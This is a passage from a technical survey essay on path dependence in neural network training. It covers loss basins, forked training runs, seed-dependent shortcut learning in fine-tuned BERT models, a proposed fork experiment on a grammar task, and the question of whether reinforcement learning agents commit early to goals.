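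In the linear model with two equal inputs, the cues differ but are equally complex. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but consider them mainly theoretical, because they expect training to make a network use all equally simple cues together. They base this expectation on results about idealized training, and their own experiments used artificial cues designed to be much easier than the photographs. If two rules are about equally easy to learn, two networks in the same basin may therefore follow different ones. This is consistent with evidence from real networks, where siblings in one basin still label some images differently.

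### Why basins might be settled early

Researchers have proposed several explanations for early commitment. Each has a proof or an exact calculation in some simple model, but none has one for the networks in the fork experiments.

One explanation is that the network soon behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights. In an exactly linear model with a convex loss, such as squared error, no barrier can exist between equally good solutions, so children forked after that point would have to share a basin. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, the tangent kernel's rate of change slowed early, which fits this account, but the kernel kept changing, so real networks are only roughly linear at that stage. Kwok and colleagues speculate that their wide, shallow network was the most stable because it was closer to linear.

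Another explanation is that the steps are too large for the local curvature, so the update rule magnifies very small differences between copies. Kwok and colleagues speculate that Adam and weight decay reduce stability by changing the curvature. This magnification can't be the whole explanation, because the copies in their experiments did not separate exponentially.

A third idea is symmetry breaking, in which interchangeable parts of a network start out nearly equal and a small early lead determines which part ends up producing the output. In a simple example, a network has two pathways, each a chain of three equal weights. If the weights are a in one chain and b in the other, the output is a³ + b³. The target is 1. With very small training steps, a and b grow at rates proportional to a² and b² respectively, so 1/b − 1/a stays constant throughout training.

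If a starts at 0.11 and b at 0.10, the first pathway's share of the output grows from 57% to about 87%. If they start at 0.011 and 0.010, the same ratio, its final share is 99.9%. Swapping the two starting values would make the second pathway dominate instead, but a change of the same size late in training would have little effect.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports this winner-takes-all pattern for small learning rates. When the learning rate is too high for a one-pathway solution to be stable, one pathway pulls ahead at first, but training later balances the two again. An early lead is therefore permanent only under some training settings. The researchers saw the same difference between small and large learning rates in a small nonlinear network.

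*A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) describes a small network that learns to imitate another. Its two starting weights determine whether it finds the best solution or gets stuck, and a sharp boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. Changing how the weights are scaled bends or straightens this boundary but never removes it. A tiny change to the weights can alter the outcome only for a run that starts near such a boundary.

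For larger networks, symmetry breaking remains a conjecture. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* treats it as an analogy that holds in some models, and notes that training never removes a network's exact symmetry under reordering of its units. The idea is also difficult to apply to forks. If the children differed only in which unit had taken which role, matching their units should have removed the barrier, but it did not in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. Either the matching algorithm failed to find the right order, or the early choice involves more than which unit takes which role.

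The barrier may also depend on the shape of the low-loss region. Suppose a curve of constant loss, with curvature at most κ, connects two solutions a distance d apart. Zhao and colleagues prove that if κd is small, every point on the straight line between the solutions is within about κd²/8 of the constant-loss region. If the loss changes by at most C per unit of distance, the barrier is at most about Cκd²/8, so halving the distance divides this bound by four. Later forks could therefore lose their barriers simply because the children end up closer together.

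Nobody has shown that the curves between real children bend little enough for this bound to be useful. In Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers, barriers rose strongly with the distance between the copies. In their fine-tuned language models, barriers and distance had little or no correlation, so distance alone can't explain which of those models end up in the same basin.

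## Loss basins and out-of-distribution behavior in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning one pretrained language model many times forks the training run at the end of pretraining. Researchers can measure the loss barriers between the fine-tuned models, then test the models on out-of-distribution sentences to check whether those in different basins also follow different rules.

These forks usually differ in more than data order. A pretrained model predicts words, so it needs a new output layer to classify sentences, and most experimenters give that layer different random starting weights in each child. In BERT-base, a language model Google released in 2018, the layer has about 2,300 of the model's 110 million weights. Even this small difference could matter, because Kwok and colleagues separated two image classifiers by changing a single weight at the start of training.

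### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each run went through the data three times, with its own output layer and data order.

On familiar data, the child models behaved very similarly. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of them gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

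McCoy and colleagues then tested the children on HANS, a set of sentence pairs including many on which common shortcuts fail, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor." A model that assumes one sentence implies another when they share words will get this pair wrong. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the children's accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best child still partly relied on the shortcut.

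Other behaviors were the same in every child. For example, the children nearly always wrongly predicted that "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The senators helped the managers," with accuracy between 0% and 4% on such pairs. The pretrained weights and the MNLI data apparently determined this mistake before the fork, while the treatment of swapped subjects still depended on chance after it.

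Some of the spread in HANS scores may depend on when training stops. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, followed ten BERT runs and found that HANS scores fluctuated during training while MNLI accuracy changed smoothly. They attribute this mainly to the test pairs being so similar that a small change in the model can flip many answers at once. A child run's final score is therefore a noisy measure of the rule it has learned.

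### Measuring basins with the convexity gap

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss landscape has many equally attractive low points, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested the connection between basins and behavior on three tasks:

| Task | Number of children | Familiar data | Unfamiliar test |
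|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 100, from McCoy and colleagues | MNLI | HANS |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 100 | QQP, questions from the website Quora | PAWS, questions with reordered words |
| Is a sentence acceptable English? | 48 | CoLA, examples from linguistics papers | Examples from other linguistics papers |

They first took the five MNLI models with the highest scores on HANS's word-overlap pairs and the five with the lowest. The MNLI loss stayed low along straight lines between two high scorers or two low scorers, but it usually rose between a high scorer and a low scorer.

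This was unexpected, because earlier work on images had found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a basin. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes models that share a pretrained checkpoint as much better connected than independently trained ones.

To look for basins among all 100 models, Juneja and colleagues needed a distance between any two of them. The usual barrier height, BH, is the largest rise of the loss above a straight line between its values at the two ends. This can miss a ridge if the loss falls before it rises. They therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line:

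CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β and γ of BH(βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂, γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂),

where β and γ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at both ends and at the midpoint, but 0.4 a quarter and three quarters of the way along. The barrier height is zero because no point is higher than the ends. But the part of the line between the two dips has a barrier of 0.1, so the convexity gap is 0.1.

Juneja and colleagues calculated the gap for every pair of models from the loss on 512 ordinary validation examples. They then applied spectral clustering, which maps the models so that those with small gaps between them lie close together, and divides the map into groups. A model's position relative to the two groups is its distance from the center of one minus its distance from the center of the other. The method can return two groups even when the models form a continuum, so the groups mean little unless the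 gaps show a clear division.

### What the clusters predict

The 12 MNLI models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on HANS's word-overlap pairs, while the other 88 averaged 30.1%. The clustering used only the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, so the shape of the loss landscape on familiar data contained information about behavior on unfamiliar sentences. Gaps in the training loss also predicted HANS scores.

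Models in both clusters used shortcuts. Those in the small cluster behaved as if a sentence were an unordered collection of words. Those in the large cluster relied more on grammar, but they were more likely to accept any clause within a sentence as true, a shortcut that depends on grammar. A model using this shortcut would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

Basin and behavior are only partly connected. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the connection when it describes dividing the 100 models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to dividing them by basin. The small cluster contains 12 models and the large one 88, and their mean HANS scores differ by 20.5 points, so the variance between clusters is 0.12 × 0.88 × 20.5² ≈ 44. The standard deviation of the scores is 3.3 points within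 the small cluster and 11.0 within the large one, so the variance within clusters is 0.12 × 3.3² + 0.88 × 11.0² ≈ 108. Cluster membership therefore accounts for 44/(44 + 108), or about 29%, of the variance in these scores.

A model's exact position on the map predicts its score better, because models near the boundary behave a little like those on the other side. Juneja and colleagues found a correlation of magnitude 0.65 between position and HANS score when they used only 256 examples to measure the gaps, and a stronger correlation with 512. With the ordinary barrier height, the magnitude was 0.49.

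Juneja and colleagues also checked whether the word-overlap models simply lay in narrower valleys. They measured sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise when the weights move a tiny distance in the worst direction, and found that it predicted HANS scores much less well. This makes sense because sharpness describes only a model's immediate surroundings, and these can be equally steep in two valleys whose models follow different rules.

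The plain distance between two models' weights was a stronger alternative, since it also produced clear clusters that predicted behavior. The barriers may therefore not be what matters most. However, Juneja and colleagues report that the size of the gap depended on distance differently within clusters than between them, which suggests that the two measures are not interchangeable. Differences in the order of units are unlikely to explain the barriers. When the researchers tried to match units within the attention heads (the parts of the model that carry information between words), the best match they found left every unit in place.

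A more serious qualification is that the clusters also differed in accuracy on familiar data. The large cluster averaged 84.4% on MNLI and the small one 83.9%. This half-point gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the large cluster, compared with 1.9 times for the HANS gap. But overall quality can't fully explain the MNLI clusters, because the less accurate cluster did better on the clause shortcut.

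The evidence that the clusters learned different rules is weaker for the paraphrase task. Their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed paraphrases, were 87.9 and 87.2 on familiar questions, a gap of seven standard deviations. On PAWS, they were 43.6 and 42.4. This small gap on PAWS means the clusters differed very little in their use of the word-overlap shortcut, though Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS may not capture the real difference between them.

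The CoLA experiment was the closest to a pure fork, because its 48 children apparently differed only in data order. All but one ended in the same basin, and the exception scored highest on unfamiliar sentences. If basins were unrelated to behavior, that model would still have a 1 in 48 chance of scoring highest, so the result is suggestive but rests on a single model.

### Whether a basin traps a run

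Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps among the 100 paraphrase models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center as training continued, while some word-overlap models near the boundary drifted toward the other cluster. The researchers conclude that basins trap some runs, and that it may be possible to detect early in training which shortcut a finished model will use.

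The first part of this conclusion has some support. If a run's early position predicts its final one, the early network already contained information about where it would end up. If the two positions have a correlation of r across many runs, at least r² of the variance in the final position was already settled. Juneja and colleagues graph the movement but don't report a correlation, so it's hard to say how reliable an early prediction would be. It would be least reliable near the boundary.

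The evidence for predicting shortcuts is weaker. It comes from the paraphrase task, where the two clusters differed by only 1.2 points on the unfamiliar test. So a model could become fixed in its cluster while its handling of reordered questions can still change.

Following runs is also a weaker test than forking each one midway, because each run shows only one of its possible continuations. A central model that stayed in its cluster may still have had a 20% chance of leaving.

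Runs could also look trapped for other reasons. BERT's standard recipe lowers the learning rate toward zero, so all models move less late in fine-tuning, whether or not a barrier surrounds them. Barriers can also grow just because the models on either side improve, as happened between sibling image classifiers. Two clusters can then look more separate even if each run is as likely as before to switch clusters.

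Forking one of these runs would take less compute than training the original models. Fine-tuning the 100 paraphrase models took about 500 GPU-hours (hours of work for one specialized chip), or five per model. Training 20 children from each of five points, at 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50% of fine-tuning, would take as much compute as about 82 full runs, or 410 GPU-hours for one parent. Kwok and colleagues forked BERT midway through fine-tuning and measured barriers, but they did not test which shortcuts the children used.

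### Rules that appear later in fine-tuning

The paraphrase and MNLI models were trained for three epochs, which may be too few to tell whether a shortcut is permanent. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs. Accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Accuracy on PAWS also kept rising after accuracy on the paraphrase task leveled off.

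Tu and colleagues traced the late improvement to a few counterexamples in the training data. MNLI contains 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. When they removed pairs with high word overlap that broke the shortcut, HANS accuracy fell sharply, while removing the same number of random pairs did little harm.

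Juneja and colleagues considered whether the word-overlap models only needed more training, and rejected this because the models central to their cluster stayed in it. But they followed those models for only three epochs. A model that seems trapped then might leave its basin by the tenth epoch, or learn to handle the counterexamples without leaving. Tu and colleagues did not measure barriers, so we can't distinguish these possibilities from their results.

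Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, studied how this late learning happens inside BERT. They removed different sets of attention heads from a fine-tuned model to find smaller subnetworks that still did well on MNLI. If the shortcut and the better rule had competed during training, separate sets of heads should have implemented them.

Nine of BERT's 144 heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that relied entirely on shortcuts. Several of the nine respond to words that occur in both sentences. All nine were already present just before the model began to improve on HANS, and removing them from the finished model greatly reduced its HANS accuracy. The better rule therefore seems to build on the shortcut, with additional heads using the output of the early ones.

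This complicates the high path dependence view that Hebbar and Hubinger describe. The early circuit survived to the end of training, as that view predicts, but the model's behavior on unfamiliar sentences still changed. Finding a shortcut circuit early in a run is therefore not enough to predict that the finished model will rely on the shortcut.

### Other models and larger ones

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all 100 of their models from the same pretrained BERT, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the result depends on the pretraining run. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares BERT models from several pretraining runs, measuring gender bias in how they decide whom a pronoun refers to. Most of the variation in bias came from differences between the pretrained models, so much of the outcome for this behavior was settled before fine-tuning began.

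Whether the two clusters appear also depends on the model and the fine-tuning method. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters in RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, although the barriers were about as large as BERT's. RoBERTa also did better on HANS. In BERT, the clusters largely disappeared when they trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the rest. Training that layer first gives the children similar output layers, so its random initialization may have caused much of the original split.

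Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, found no barriers between pairs of T5-base models fine-tuned on MNLI. They also pretrained a RoBERTa model themselves and fine-tuned two copies from each of several checkpoints. From 6,250 pretraining steps onward, accuracy did not drop between the copies. However, they repeated each experiment only three times, so they could easily have missed a small second basin. If fine-tuned copies of T5 split 88 to 12 between two basins, as BERT's did, two copies would share a basin 79% of the time, and all three pairs would do so about half the time.

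Studies of newer and larger models cover only parts of the question. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports loss barriers on straight lines between separately fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, and curved paths that avoid them. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and represents each change to them as a product of two small matrices. Since different pairs of matrices can have the same product, some of the barrier may come from how LoRA stores a change rather than from differences in what the models do.

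In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested behavior but did not measure loss barriers. They fine-tuned OPT models with up to 30 billion weights and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion, using 128 training examples and three runs for each model. After training on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1 ± 0.1% on familiar pairs and 58.8 ± 5.6% on HANS. The largest OLMo 2 model scored 98.0 ± 0.1% and 66.7 ± 2.6%. So even in models nearly 300 times the size of BERT, accuracy can be stable on familiar pairs but vary more on HANS. Three runs are too few to show whether the solutions form clusters.

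Boglioni and colleagues also compared scores on seven tests of unfamiliar data during fine-tuning, after removing the part of each score that accuracy on familiar data could predict. Scores on two tests could rise and fall together in one model but move in opposite directions in another. So even if a model's basin reliably predicted its HANS score, it might be a poor guide to how the model handles other unfamiliar sentences.

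## When models settle on a rule: evidence from many random seeds

Most of the evidence about when networks settle on a rule comes from whole training runs repeated with different random seeds. With enough runs, researchers can see how often each outcome occurs and whether outcomes form clusters, as BERT's shortcuts did, but they can't see when each run's outcome was decided. Suppose 25 of 50 runs learn to move the main auxiliary and 25 learn to move the first one. The final scores would be the same whether the initial weights decided every case or every run stayed undecided until its last thousand steps.

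Repeated runs therefore measure the total variance of an outcome, p(1 − p), but not how much of it was settled at a given step. Checkpoints record how each network behaved during training, but they don't show which other outcomes were still possible.

### Fifty runs of a grammar task

Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on question formation, with 50 seeds for each version of the training data and 300,000 steps per run. The training questions fit both rules. The data also included declarations, which the network only had to repeat. The declarations could have any structure without revealing which auxiliary to move in a question.

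They ran the same kind of experiment on tense inflection, where the network puts a sentence into the present tense. "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should become "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles," because the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra". A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun writes "smile" instead. The training sentences again fit both rules.

Accuracy on familiar sentences reached 100% in every run of both tasks. Accuracy on the new sentences differed between seeds and often swung widely within a single run. To measure the swings, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation,

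TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where Accₜ is the accuracy on new sentences at test t and |T| is the number of tests, here about 150. A run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 100/150, or about 0.7 percentage points. A run that moves by 30 points between every two tests has a total variation of 30 points.

In question formation, runs with low total variation ended at either 0% or 100%, so they followed one rule on all the new sentences. Runs with higher total variation tended to end in between, applying neither rule consistently. This pattern held in all five mixtures of declarations the researchers tried, and the pattern in tense inflection was similar.

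Total variation doesn't give a commitment point, because it averages over the whole run. A network that swings for 150,000 steps and then settles can have the same value as one that keeps swinging half as much until the end. The learning rate also fell steadily toward zero, so some runs may have stabilized late in training only because their weights could no longer move much.

The learning curves of 30 runs on the original question data are more informative about timing. Until the training loss leveled off, all 30 looked much alike. Just after that, every run scored 0% on the new sentences, which means they all moved the first auxiliary. Accuracy began to rise only later, and it swung widely in many runs and differed greatly between seeds.

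Behavior on new inputs can therefore keep changing long after the loss levels off. Someone who stopped these runs when the loss leveled off would have found 30 networks with the same wrong rule, and might have concluded that the architecture and data always produce it. Although the networks behaved identically at that step, some may already have been certain to switch to the main-auxiliary rule, and others certain not to.

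### How the training data affect commitment

Whether runs settle, and on which rule, depends heavily on the declarations. Qin and colleagues call data complex if they contain center-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." A network can predict the verbs of right-branching sentences fairly well from nearby words, but for center-embedded sentences it has to track which subject belongs to which verb.

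None of the 50 networks trained without center-embedded declarations learned the main-auxiliary rule. Networks that saw only center-embedded declarations strongly favored it. Replacing 1% of those declarations with right-branching ones made the rule noticeably less likely. When 10% of the declarations were right-branching, the stable runs split, with some ending near 0% and others near 100%.

Accuracy swung the most at intermediate levels of diversity, which the researchers measure as the number of different sentence structures among the declarations. With few structures, training was fairly stable, but most networks did not learn a general rule. They moved the main auxiliary in structures they had seen and in similar ones, and guessed on the rest. With many structures, training was also stable, and most networks settled on one rule.

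A stable score doesn't always mean that the network has learned a rule. Networks trained only on right-branching declarations scored about 25%, roughly the level of guessing. Adding 1% of center-embedded declarations was enough to make them follow the first-auxiliary rule consistently. Stability is linked to commitment only when the data are varied enough for the network to learn a general rule.

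With the same architecture and optimizer, the training data determines whether every seed learns the same rule or different seeds can learn different rules. The grammar task can therefore show high or low path dependence, depending on about one in ten of the declarations in that data.

### Initial weights or data order

Qin and colleagues state in their appendix that they varied both the initial weights and the data order between runs. Their results therefore can't show whether the initial weights already favored one rule, which would be the simplest form of early commitment.

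*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varies data order and initialization separately, comparing models trained with three data orders and five initializations. Both affected accuracy on unfamiliar data by about the same amount, but neither affected accuracy on familiar data.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five language models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two factors had independent effects that added up, the combined figure would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but either source of randomness alone seems to produce nearly all the variation. Summers and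 Dinneen found much the same when they changed a single digit of one weight.

Yang and Park (2026) crossed the two factors in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups.

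The 278 pretraining runs differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. The scores tailed off rather than forming two clusters. A network can reach 20.5% without relating the two groups of cities, and 216 runs scored no higher than that. Only 15 scored 30% or more.

To find out whether good runs had good initial weights, Yang and Park took ten seeds and trained a network on every combination of their initial weights and data orders, 100 networks in all. A seed's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under the other nine data orders, and 0.02 with the average score of its data order under the other initial weights. The best of the ten seeds scored well because of its particular combination of initial weights and data order, neither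 of which did well in other combinations.

Training ten networks from the same initial weights but with different data orders is equivalent to forking a run at step 0. The experiment suggests that initialization had little effect on the outcome, but with only ten seeds, it could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.5.

The same paper also contains evidence about later commitment. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the checkpoint at which the loss on held-out data first reached a fixed value. The resulting scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the finished pretraining runs. The square of 0.84 is 0.71, so at least 71% of the variance in the final scores was already settled when the networks reached that loss. The difference was not visible in the networks' performance on the pretraining tasks at any checkpoint.

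This result gives only a rough idea of when the runs committed to a rule. The runs reached the chosen loss anywhere from 35% of the way through pretraining to the end. For the slowest runs, the two checkpoints were almost the same, which raises the correlation. Still, the outcome seems to have been mostly undecided at step 0 and mostly settled at some point before the end. Forking the runs between those points would show when it became settled.

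### Why larger models can look deterministic

Outcomes that cluster across seeds may also explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the distribution of scores had two peaks, one near zero and one from runs that had learned to add the longer numbers.

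The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped from one peak to the other as soon as successes outnumbered failures. If the chance of success were 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four successive sizes, a laboratory that trained one model of each size might well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size.

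The same arithmetic makes large models look deterministic. If 97% of runs succeed, five runs will all succeed 86% of the time. Failure is still possible, but few experiments include enough runs to find it. In such a setup, the data and architecture largely determine the outcome before training begins, leaving little variation for a fork to explain.

Zhao and colleagues found two peaks in pretrained language models as well. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most models scored near zero. With 10%, the models split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% questions, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B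 did the same at only 10%.

The two peaks also appeared in the models' loss on the test questions, so they were not an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong. The loss on the training data had a single peak.

It's less clear what the Qwen result implies about pretraining from scratch. All 80 models kept most of the same pretrained weights, so they are closer to forks of one finished model after a very large disturbance than to separate pretraining runs. The low group also failed mainly because its models did not answer in the multiple-choice format, so the two groups are not like two rival rules that both fit the training data.

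The grammar task is a better test of competing rules, and on this task deeper networks were individually more consistent but disagreed more sharply with one another. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks of each depth on data with mostly center-embedded declarations. Training ran for 600,000 steps, twice as long as in the earlier experiments. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on the new sentences, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some ended at 0%.

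### Agreement between seeds during pretraining

Grammar tasks use tiny vocabularies and artificial sentences. For ordinary text, van der Wal and colleagues provide the PolyPythias, 50 pretraining runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds change both the initial weights and how documents are combined into batches.

They measured how often two seeds choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa,

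κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If chance agreement is 25%, two models that agree on 62.5% of questions have κ = 0.5. On easy science questions, agreement with the original seed peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The researchers suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models were choosing the same wrong answers before they had learned much, not because they had learned the same thing.

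At step 10,000, 7% of the way through the run, a model's agreement with its own final answers was about 0.5, roughly the same as the agreement between two finished models from different seeds. It rose afterward. The model's eventual differences from other seeds were therefore hardly visible in its answers at that step. A cleaner test would compare its answers at step 10,000 with another seed's final answers.

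Two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low scores. Statistics of their weights, such as average size and spread, differed from those of the other runs long before the scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably from such statistics.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that PolyPythias models give to each possible next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

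KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)],

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for token s. It is zero if the models make identical predictions. Averaged over five seeds per size and thousands of tokens, it went through four phases:

| Training steps | Predictions of different seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly change | Give every token a similar probability |
| 16 to 256 | Converge quickly | Learn how common each token is, without using context |
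| 256 to 2,000 | Diverge quickly | Begin to use context, in different ways |
| After 2,000 | Slowly reconverge, except in the smallest models | Get better at using earlier parts of the text |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models became better at predicting text while becoming less like one another. Larger models then reconverged faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. One of the five models at the largest size, 410 million weights, had loss spikes, which if anything makes that size look less convergent than it normally is.

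Reconvergence is evidence against permanent early commitment, at least for common predictions. The models had separated within the first 1.4% of training, and later training undid part of that separation, which fits the low path dependence view. But this is an average across words. By the end, the models agreed well on frequent words and function words such as "the", but they agreed less on rare words than they had at initialization. Models may also diverge on rules that matter only in unusual sentences.

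None of these comparisons separates differences that were already settled from those that arose later. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, did so by forking pretraining itself. They trained small models that predict text one character at a time, copied them at four points, and gave each copy the remaining data in a different order. They measured disagreement by how much the loss fell when they pooled the copies' predictions, since pooling identical models gains nothing. Compared with fully independent runs, the share of disagreement lost by forking was roughly

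lost share = 0.857 (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies had in common.

For models with similar predictions, this measure behaves like a variance, so the lost share is roughly the settled part of the total. The formula gives 8% for a fork at 0.5% of training, 34% at 12.5% and 63% at the halfway point. The formula is wrong at the end of training, where it gives 86% even though the copies would be identical. Over the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, predictions settled gradually, and no step stood out as a commitment point. In the image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues, by contrast, the basin was fixed within the first fifth of training.

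Average predictions could settle gradually even if a network settles on a particular rule suddenly. Thousands of small choices, each fixed abruptly at a different time, would also produce a smooth average.

### A fork experiment for the grammar task

Question formation would be a good place to look for a rule's commitment point. The networks are small, the two rules give opposite answers on the test sentences, and some mixtures of declarations are known to produce both outcomes. With the mixture that has 10% right-branching declarations, the experiment could go as follows:

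1. Train 40 parents with different seeds, and save the full state of each at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the 300,000 steps.
2. From every checkpoint, train two children for the remaining steps. Each child gets a new data order but keeps the parent's optimizer state and learning-rate schedule.
3. Average each child's accuracy on the new sentences over its last ten tests, so that a single swing can't decide the result. Above 50%, count it as following the main-auxiliary rule. Record separately whether it is above 95% or below 5%, the thresholds that Qin and colleagues use for commitment to a rule.
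4. For each fork step, count the pairs of children that follow different rules.

The parents and children together would take about as much compute as 586 full runs, a little more than twice the 250 that Qin and colleagues trained for their five mixtures.

If D is the share of pairs that disagree and p is the overall share of runs that learn the main-auxiliary rule, then

settled share = 1 − D/[2p(1 − p)].

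When p is 0.5, half of the pairs should disagree if nothing is settled. If only 4 of the 40 pairs disagree, D is 0.1 and the settled share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 94%. That interval is narrow enough to tell early commitment from late. An experimenter could then add 20 children for a few parents at the steps where D falls fastest.

These invented figures show the percentage of pairs that would disagree in three cases, with p = 0.5:

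| Fork at | Early commitment | Late commitment | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2% | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| 40% | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| 80% | 0 | 5 | 45 |

If the initial weights decided the rule, the pairs would already agree in the first row. Early commitment would be most striking in forks made just after the training loss levels off. The parents might all score 0% on the new sentences at that step, as the 30 runs on the original data did. If their rules were already fixed, one parent's children would still all learn the main-auxiliary rule, while another's would all keep the first-auxiliary rule. Researchers could then search the parents' weights for what made their children differ.

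If runs commit late, children of the same parent would still split at that step, and nobody could predict a child's final rule with certainty by examining the parent. If runs never commit, the children would keep swinging between the rules, and their final scores would depend largely on when training stopped. Their accuracies would then often lie between 5% and 95%, so the experiment needs to record these intermediate results separately.

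The falling learning rate could make models look committed late in training, since at 80% of the run it is only a fifth of its starting value. Repeating the late forks with a constant learning rate would test this. It would also be useful to train one child on only right-branching declarations after the fork, to see whether a rule that survives a new data order also survives data that favor the competing rule.

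Measuring the loss barrier between each pair of child runs would take almost no extra compute. If the barriers disappeared for forks at 3% of training but the rules still differed for forks at 40%, then a network could settle into a loss basin long before its grammatical rule was fixed.

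## From loss basins to goals: reinforcement learning agents

If a network can settle into a basin long before it settles on a grammatical rule, early commitment to basins may not carry over to goals. The argument that it does carry over has three premises:

1. Training commits a network to a loss basin early.
2. The basin settles how the finished network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.
3. For an agent, that behavior includes which goal it pursues.

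If all three were strictly true, an agent's goal would be fixed as soon as its loss basin was. In the image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues studied, the basin was fixed within about the first fifth of training.

### How well the premises hold

The forks of image classifiers support the first premise directly, but those networks learned from a fixed set of labeled pictures, while reinforcement learning agents learn from rewards for their own actions. The best evidence that the premise extends to reinforcement learning comes from language models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move toward those that score well. Mixtures of the two solutions were about as accurate as the solutions themselves, so two very different methods ended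 in one basin. The comparison used only three mixtures per pair and measured only accuracy on the tasks. It is also weak evidence about agents that learn a game from random weights, because researchers have mostly measured those agents' behavior and not the barriers between their solutions.

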